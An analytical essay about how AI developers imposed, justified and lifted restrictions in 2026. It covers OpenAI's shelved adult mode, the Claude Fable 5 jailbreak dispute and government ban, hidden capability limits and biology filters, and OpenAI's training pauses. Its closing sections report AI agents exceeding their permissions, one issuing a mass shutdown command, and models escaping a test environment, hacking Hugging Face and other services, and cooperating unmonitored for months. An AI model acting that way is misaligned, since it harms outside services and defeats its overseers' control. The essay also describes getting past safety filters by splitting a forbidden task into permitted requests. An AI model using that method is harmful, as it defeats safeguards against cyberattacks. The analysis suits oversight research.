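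Even a perfect age check would have addressed only part of the risk. In 2021 Adler was concerned about vulnerable users of any age, and OpenAI's own advisers later raised the same concern. The company had announced its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) on the same day as Altman's post, saying that it would remain responsible for its own decisions. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported that the council's eight members unanimously opposed adult mode in January. They expected erotica to encourage unhealthy emotional dependence, and one member warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". They also thought minors would find ways to get access.

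OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead. The Decoder also reported that Altman hadn't warned staff before his October post, and that employees had raised their own worries about compulsive use and increasingly extreme content. Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, lost her job soon after objecting to the plan. OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to her objection and cites an allegation of discrimination, which Beiermeister calls "absolutely false", according to TechRadar.

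### How OpenAI shelved the plan

In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed adult mode again, this time without a new date. In Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*, a spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users but still believed in "treating adults like adults". On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The company now wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) adds that OpenAI cited a lack of hard data on the effects.

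The data had been just as limited in October, when Altman was confident enough to name a month, but other problems had since emerged or become harder to ignore. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and that when engineers trained them on explicit material, they also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out. Some investors saw "relatively small upside" in a product that could damage the company's reputation. OpenAI was also facing at least eight lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for users' deaths.

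Gus Hurwitz, a scholar of technology law, told Axios that he would look at the retreat first as "simply a pure business decision" (*What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means*, 2026). This is plausible, since OpenAI closed its video app Sora the same week and was preparing to court investors. It's hard to say how much the council's advice mattered. The council had no power to stop the launch, and OpenAI continued with the plan for about two months after hearing its objections. If the business case had been stronger, OpenAI might have gone ahead despite the same advice.

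Adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI has meanwhile used age prediction to add restrictions. In August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that the chatbot has feelings. It enrols users automatically when the system detects that they are under 18, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, then tested the teen version and found that its safeguards weren't working as OpenAI had promised, according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (October 2026).

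## Claude Mythos and Fable 5: withheld, released, withdrawn and restored

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. It set a condition for wider release but no date, whereas OpenAI had announced a launch month for adult mode in October 2025, before it had a working age check. Anthropic judged that it had met its condition by 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, a filtered model of the same class. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. The government lifted the ban on 30 June.

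Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview and to release Fable 5, but the government imposed the June restriction and decided when it ended. Unlike the developers in the other cases here, which judged their own evidence for lifting a restriction, Anthropic had to persuade the government to lift this one.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but Anthropic worried about its skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reported that the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into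 complete control of the machine.

Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, so the restriction could only give defenders a head start.

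Anthropic said that before it released models of this class widely, it needed safeguards to detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards first on a less capable Opus model. This requirement came closer to a condition for lifting the restriction than the review date OpenAI had set for GPT-2. But Anthropic didn't say which tests the safeguards had to pass or what error rate it would accept, so it could set the standard later.

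### The case for releasing Fable 5

By June, Anthropic had changed the safeguards, but the model itself was no safer. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to trusted partners and without the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger.

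*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable 5's classifiers, which flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Flagged requests go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the system tells the user. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

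Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. With this safety margin, someone who gets slightly past the filter should reach only low-risk material. Anthropic accepted the burden on users because it wanted to release the model quickly, and said it hoped to narrow the filters as soon as possible. The fallback operated in fewer than 5% of sessions, but this figure measures inconvenience to users rather than safety.

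For the safeguards' strength, Anthropic offered several test results:

- Outside testers in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding flaws, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Such a jailbreak lets someone use a model as if its safeguards weren't there.
- An outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The model complied with none.
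- In Anthropic's own tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

The 1,000 hours of testing offer only limited reassurance. If testers of that skill found a universal jailbreak once every 330 hours on average, they would have about a one in 20 chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. A criminal group could spend 330 hours looking for one, and more skilled attackers may need far less time. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's model card as reporting that the UK institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days.

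Anthropic aimed to make universal jailbreaks take so much time and resources to develop that it could catch attackers before they used one at scale. It never claimed that Fable 5 was impossible to jailbreak. The tests are good evidence that Fable 5 was harder to jailbreak than earlier Claude models. But it was also more dangerous once jailbroken, so its safeguards had to improve at least as much as its hacking ability. Anthropic believed they had, and said that Fable 5's risks were comparable to those of models already on the market, but none of the tests measured this directly.

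Outsiders examined the safeguards before the launch; OpenAI could not say the same when it announced adult mode. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had also tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

### The government's order

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned senior officials that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to provide information about cyberattacks that it was supposed to withhold. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) describes several calls that followed between officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull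 the model, but David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly after he refused.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday. It barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived and including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

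The administration had given two reasons. Sacks wrote about the jailbreak, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. A better filter would help with the jailbreak but would do little to stop a foreign agency that had obtained Mythos 5. The jailbreak also can't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since its users already had a version without the cybersecurity filters.

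Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it couldn't establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

The government relaxed its order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

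According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks originally said that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. The final terms went beyond the jailbreak. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments in Lutnick's letter ending the controls: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions.

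### What the evidence established

Anthropic set out its evidence on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same problems to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

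This comparison is the right one because the government feared that people would gain the special hacking ability of a Mythos-class model, and the reported results did not require it. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the research, also concluded that it showed ordinary defensive work, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Dozens of other specialists said in an open letter that other models could reproduce the results.

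But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, so it can't rule out that the same technique would have produced more dangerous results on a harder target. To find out, testers would have to use it on problems that only a Mythos-class model can solve. Anthropic described no such test in its announcement, although it concluded that the technique hadn't exposed any hacking ability unique to Mythos.

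Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It added that what still got through wasn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The block rate is high, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles new techniques. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, repeated attempts may fail for the same reason, and they give Anthropic more chances to detect them through monitoring.

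Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reported that they agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". This is the most important outside check in the episode, but the public has only Anthropic's account of it, without the test results. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, its finding weakens the case for withdrawing the model.

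The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. If Anthropic was right that the technique revealed nothing that weaker models couldn't provide, blocking it improved safety very little and made Fable 5 less useful. The change met the government's demand for a fix, but it is much less clear whether the safety benefit justified the extra false positives.

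### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Much of the dispute was about how serious the jailbreak was, and the two sides had no common way to measure that. Anthropic proposed a scale together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft of this Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

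An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to find its level. The table applies them to the Amazon report.

| Criterion | What it measures | The Amazon report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack it works on | Apparently low: several flaws, but only one exploit demonstration |
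| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack | Probably low: Moussouris described a manual process with several steps |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Low while it stayed with trusted researchers, high if a Chinese-linked group already had it |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, the lowest level on the scale, regardless of the other criteria. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak that led to an 18-day ban should get that rating.

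It makes sense to give capability gain this much weight, because a jailbreak adds little danger if it provides only what people can get elsewhere. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because any scanner can find the flaw.

The early stop also means that a single disputed judgment can determine the whole score. If an independent tester found that the Amazon technique gave attackers even a small advantage, the other criteria would start to count, and the unproven report of Chinese use would matter a great deal. The draft partly guards against understatement by letting assessors raise the calculated level but never lower it. But it doesn't specify who should do the assessing, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in a scale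 on which its own incident scores zero.

CNAS proposed a different test, run by government agencies. They would assess how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it survives long conversations and autonomous tasks, how dangerous the resulting material is, and how many people can reproduce it. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and try them on other companies' models. The criteria overlap heavily with Anthropic's. The larger difference is that the developer wouldn't produce the main evidence about its own model.

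### The argument over an ad hoc process

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and said the law didn't require them to review this kind of letter. S&P Global (2026) reported that Representative Pramila Jayapal raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement, and that Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, called it "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

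The legal basis was also uncertain. The department relied on a 2018 law that lets it control emerging technologies. One export-control expert said it had never used that power before. Other experts doubted that the power applied, because Anthropic's customers use its models remotely and the company doesn't export a copy.

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that seemed to take a lighter approach. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The NSA would decide which models had hacking abilities advanced enough to qualify. Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The text states that nothing in this part of the executive order authorises mandatory licensing.

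The Commerce Department used a different law, so it didn't strictly contradict the executive order. But when a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't. That threat makes the framework voluntary only in a fairly weak sense.

Without published criteria to cite in its defence, the administration also could not easily dispel a more serious suspicion, that the June order was connected to an earlier dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection. Senator Mark Warner accepted that some models might warrant export restrictions but questioned whether objective security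 concerns were driving this one.

There is still a good case for government involvement. Anthropic was judging the safeguards on a product it wanted to sell, while preparing to list its shares. Officials may have intelligence about foreign attackers that companies cannot see. Anthropic itself supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

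Acting quickly can also be right. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a newsletter commentary on the episode, gives the administration some benefit of the doubt because officials acted on urgent information from a trusted third party and ended the ban in under three weeks. Similar reasoning justified withdrawing GPT-4o's flattering update before OpenAI understood the cause. If a jailbreak might give attackers access to Mythos-level hacking, officials shouldn't have to prove that it does before asking for a short suspension.

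That argument is stronger for the first few days than for the next two weeks. Withdrawing Fable 5 disrupted customers worldwide who had begun to rely on it, and the order took Mythos 5 away from people using it to repair critical software. The decisive check was also fairly simple. Anthropic had already reported on 12 June that other public models could find the same flaws. CAISI could have repeated the comparison, tried the technique on harder problems and published a short summary. The government could then have lifted the order or explained why it was still necessary.

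### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, met a similar obstacle before its launch. Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that two White House offices had asked the company to limit the model to a small group of approved partners while the administration built its testing framework. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI complied, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 organisations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026).

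In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this kind of government access process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. OpenAI judged that the model did not reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The model found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself under the test conditions.

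CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The public release began on 9 July, 13 days after the preview. This restriction was much gentler than Anthropic's, since it came as a request and took away nothing customers already had. But OpenAI had said only that wider access would come "in the coming weeks", not what test result would end the preview, so outsiders couldn't tell what the extra testing had settled.

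Accounts conflict over who made the decision. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release its model. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. Yet a week earlier Lutnick had written publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. If officials can hold back a model by request and then deny having approved its release, neither they nor the company has to answer for the decision.

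## Claude Fable 5's filters: made visible, then narrowed

Anthropic also changed Fable 5's restrictions twice in the summer of 2026 without a government order. In June, after researchers protested, it stopped hiding one of them from users. In August it narrowed the biology filter, which had been blocking students and patients as well as potential attackers. Making a restriction visible required little new evidence about risk, because the restriction stayed in force. Answering more biology questions required more, because Anthropic believed the model could help someone develop a biological weapon.

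### The limit that users couldn't see

At launch, users saw a notice when Fable 5's main filters passed a request to a weaker model, but they saw no notice when one other restriction applied. This restriction covered requests about building frontier language models, such as help designing AI chips or the systems that spread training across many machines. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but deliberately less well than it could.

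Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. Willison (2026) quoted the paragraph, which said the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a post by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, also quotes the methods. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, shift the model's internal activity while it wrote an answer, or retrain a small part of the model to give weaker help. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

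Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says the company feared speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous models without comparable safeguards. The company was unsure how severe this risk was. Anthropic's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the company argued that a technical limit would also hold back the developers most willing to break the terms.

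The protests began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported on 10 June that Anthropic would make the limit visible. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic published a revised system card the next day.

The limit remained, and the revised card gives the same examples of restricted work as the original. Anthropic's apps now sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal with a reason, unless they had set up a fallback. Some were therefore worse off in one respect, because they now got no answer instead of a weakened one. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filter.

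### What the protest did and didn't change

Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in such an underhand way, and the complaint about secrecy was strong. A researcher who gets poor code from Fable 5 might spend weeks on the wrong problem or abandon a good idea. Secrecy also interferes with the study of AI. Anthropic tests its models for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability, and outsiders running similar tests couldn't have distinguished a model's own sandbagging from reduced performance imposed by Anthropic.

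Hiding a limit also hides its false positives. Users can report a filter that blocks a harmless request, but they can't report a weakened answer if they don't know it was weakened, so nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the 0.03% estimate.

Hiding a filter has some merit, because a determined user who sees a block knows to rephrase the request and try again. Anthropic's own automated attacker uses such feedback when it tests the cybersecurity filter. But that argument applies at least as well to biology, where a successful attacker could do far more damage, and Anthropic had made the biology filter visible from the start.

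Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the secrecy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Making the limit visible only partly addresses Ball's objection and doesn't address Howard's.

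The filter serves Anthropic's stated purpose crudely because it screens requests by topic. It blocks a rival with excellent safeguards as readily as a careless one, and it protects Anthropic's business in both cases. The system card calls the original version "competitive use safeguards" in a heading. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, considers both motives legitimate and thinks the serious mistake was the secrecy. That seems right with regard to a company's freedom to choose its customers. But if Anthropic wants outsiders to accept the limit as a safety measure, it would help to exempt developers who can show that their safeguards are good.

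Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that Fable 5 would hold back people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. This was a fair description of the biology filter, but it probably overstates the effect of the AI-development limit, which Anthropic says should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

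Fable 5 kept the classifiers that earlier Claude models had used against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic added a much broader one because it was less sure than before about what the underlying model, Mythos 5, could do. It judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the capability threshold of being able to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. But it said this judgment was much less clear than for previous models, and thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts.

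The most worrying result came from an exercise with a harmless goal. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists, so Anthropic could see whether the model made up for missing expertise. Anthropic repeated the exercise with five biologists for the next version, Mythos 5.1, and graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others.

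Biology is hard to filter because much of it is dual-use, meaning the same work can help or harm people. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from snake venom, for example, and they have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic chose to block nearly the whole subject at launch rather than delay the model by weeks or months while it built a more precise filter.

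A tester writing as seconds0 put 120 harmless academic questions to Fable 5, and the filter blocked 43 of them. It blocked every question on high-school biology but only 73% of those on virology, and none on mathematics or philosophy. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. This was a small test on one version of the filter, but it suggests that many of the blocked requests had little to do with dangerous material.

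### How Anthropic rewrote the filter

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, describes several weeks of work:

1. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed requests from blocked ones, and described harmless uses in detail.
2. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes.
3. It created new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.
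4. It checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful requests and dual-use research while letting more harmless requests through.

In Anthropic's testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Users could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, lab results and coursework, and health professionals could get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

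Anthropic's diagram of the change shows the filter's boundary moving through the launch version's safety margin, towards the dual-use requests. Anthropic also said the classifier had become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones.

Making the filters more precise doesn't reduce safety, but narrowing their safety margin leaves less room for mistakes. Readers can't tell from the 85% figure how much of the reduction came from each change.

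### Why an 85% drop says little about missed harm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fable 5 receives a million biology requests and 200 of them are seriously harmful. The launch filter blocks 900,000 requests, including 198 of the harmful ones. The new filter blocks 135,000, which is 85% fewer. The table shows three versions of the new filter that would all produce this drop.

| Invented example | Launch filter | New filter, equally good at catching harm | New filter, somewhat worse | New filter, much worse |
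|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests blocked | 900,000 | 135,000 | 135,000 | 135,000 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 198 | 198 | 180 | 100 |
| Harmful requests missed | 2 | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| Share of harmful requests missed | 1% | 1% | 10% | 50% |

Users would notice no difference between these three filters. Even the worst lets through only 98 more harmful requests than the launch filter, and those are among 765,000 requests it no longer blocks, so a developer has to measure the miss rate separately.

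Anthropic checked the new classifier against harmful and dual-use content, which makes the worst case in the table unlikely. But it published no miss rate for either version of the filter. It said only that the new one would "generally trigger", which could mean catching 99% of harmful requests or 90%.

The update seems sensible. If the launch filter was blocking all high-school biology, Anthropic could remove many false positives without allowing anything close to dangerous material, and it kept blocking the fields that worried it most. Fable 5 also had older weapons classifiers and was trained to refuse harmful requests, so a harmful request that the new filter missed wouldn't necessarily get a harmful answer.

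Still, a test of both filters on the same harmful requests would settle the matter, and it wouldn't have to be enormous. If a filter missed 1% of such requests, it would have only about a 5% chance of catching 300 independent ones in a row, so catching all 300 would be good evidence that its miss rate is below 1%.

The choice of test requests matters more than their number. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. They could now also disguise them as uses that the revised rules allow, such as a patient's question about lab results or a student's homework, so a useful test would include harmful requests presented in these ways.

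### The cybersecurity filter in September

Anthropic published more of this kind of evidence when it changed its cybersecurity filter. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1, which kept the biology safeguards but allowed more defensive security work. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic also had a commercial reason for the change. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

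Under the main rule change, Fable 5.1 may look for software flaws in source code, the form programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the form computers run. Defenders usually have their own software's source code and attackers often don't, so this rule should help defenders more. It will also block some legitimate work, such as checking a purchased program whose source code the buyer can't see.

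Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage filter. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic for cybersecurity content. It passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin than it did for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

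Anthropic tested both kinds of error:

- **Harmful requests.** The filter reached the top of the scale on a set of harmful examples covering every category it is meant to block.
- **Harmless requests.** Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity traffic and had a language model pick out purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5.
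- **Deliberate attacks.** An automated attacker could send Fable 5.1 up to 400 messages per task, see which ones the filter blocked, and go back to try another approach. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5.

These results support the claim that Anthropic reduced false positives without making the filter noticeably easier to defeat. But Anthropic chose the examples, and a test on which a filter gets top marks can't show how it would do on harder cases.

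An outside company, Trajectory Labs, found a problem that such a test would miss. Its staff spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. They found no universal jailbreak and didn't get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in 10 of the 11 possible breaks they reported, they split a forbidden task into smaller requests that Anthropic's rules allow, such as a fix for a flaw and a test to check the fix. Anthropic doesn't count these as failures of the filter, because each request was permitted. An attacker would care only whether the pieces added up to something useful, and could use another model for the missing parts.

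The same system card has no comparable section on the biology filter's coverage, although Fable 5.1 uses that filter too. Biologists could presumably split up a dangerous project in much the same way, so a good test of the filter would have to cover whole projects as well as single requests.

### Would publishing the miss rate help attackers?

Anthropic could reply that such figures are dangerous to publish. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes earlier protections against biological and other weapons. Anthropic released it only in redacted form, partly because some details "could enable threat actors". A list of the topics on which a filter often fails would show attackers where to concentrate. Even a single overall figure could encourage them if it was high.

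This is a good reason to withhold the test questions and the results for each topic, but a weaker reason to withhold an overall rate. Attackers can already learn something about the filter by sending requests and seeing which ones trigger a fallback. Anthropic also published an overall result for cybersecurity, where attackers could use the information too. Biology may deserve more caution because a single successful attack could be much worse, but that also makes it more important for someone outside the company to know the rate.

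For a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed all the redacted text to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. A reviewer could examine the biology filter in the same way and publish only whether the new version misses more harmful requests than the old one and whether the difference is acceptable.

Anthropic's next regular report, the August 2026 Risk Report, came out a week after the biology update but covered only the period up to 15 July, so it didn't include the update. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust hadn't asked for an outside review of the report. Experts gave some outside input by commenting on the new biology rules, but they weren't checking what the filter actually blocked.

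### Access for life scientists

Anthropic relies on trusted access for professional biologists instead of a looser public filter. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. In September, approved users could get Mythos 5.1 through it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the program as the way for researchers to apply for advanced capabilities in the current model.

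This is a sensible way to treat dual-use work, because a request to modify a virus may look the same whether it comes from a vaccine laboratory or an attacker. Knowing who is asking adds information that a classifier can't get from the text. But the programme also moves part of the risk from the filter to the vetting. A dishonest applicant or someone with a stolen account could use abilities that the public filter blocks, and the filter's miss rate wouldn't count these cases.

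Anthropic has had trouble keeping track of traffic outside its filters before. The August Risk Report disclosed that the company's biological-weapons classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This happened before Fable 5 and outside the verification programme, so it isn't evidence that either failed. It does mean a reviewer should ask which conversations the filter covers before asking how many harmful requests it catches.

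## OpenAI's two pauses of 2026 and the evidence for ending them

In 2026 OpenAI twice restricted its own work, whereas filters such as those on Claude Fable 5 limit what customers can do with a finished model. OpenAI first stopped its staff from using a new model that had overstepped its limits, and after a more serious incident in July it stopped part of its training. Both times it was worried about what a model might do without anyone asking. It therefore needed evidence that the model would stay within its limits, or that people would notice and stop it in time if it didn't. Evidence that the model refused harmful requests wasn't enough.

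### The long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim in geometry. The company had built the model to work by itself for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model sometimes went beyond what its users and its test environment allowed during a limited internal trial. OpenAI's existing tests hadn't covered this kind of behaviour, so the company paused access and made four changes:

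1. It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
2. It trained the model to avoid unwanted actions, partly by making it better at remembering instructions during long tasks.
3. It added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user has looked at what happened.
4. It made long sessions easier for users to inspect, including the monitor's interventions.

Monitoring whole sessions was an important improvement. Many safety controls check each action separately, but a model that works for days can reach an unacceptable result through steps that each look harmless.

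OpenAI then replayed a "small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and on 20 July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

Replaying real failures is a sensible test, but OpenAI didn't publish the number of replays, catches or misses. If there were 20 serious cases, safeguards that miss 14% of such cases would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time. OpenAI had also used observed failures to design its repairs, so the replay is better evidence about old problems than about new ones. And the model didn't always repeat its misbehaviour, so some replays may not have tested the safeguards.

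OpenAI's examples of minor misses aren't entirely reassuring either. In one, the model issued a command to shut down every program it had permission to stop, and the command did nothing only because it timed out. That is low in severity if OpenAI graded the outcome, but less clearly so if it graded what the model tried to do.

Still, restoring access was reasonable because OpenAI limited it to a small group inside the company, kept monitoring the model, and could withdraw it again. A public release would have needed much stronger evidence.

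### The Hugging Face incident and the second pause

OpenAI's monitoring did not yet cover every test and training run. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked four other services as well as Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the AI agents had been cooperating for months without OpenAI's knowledge. Constantin reported that OpenAI admitted it had never monitored the model that escaped.

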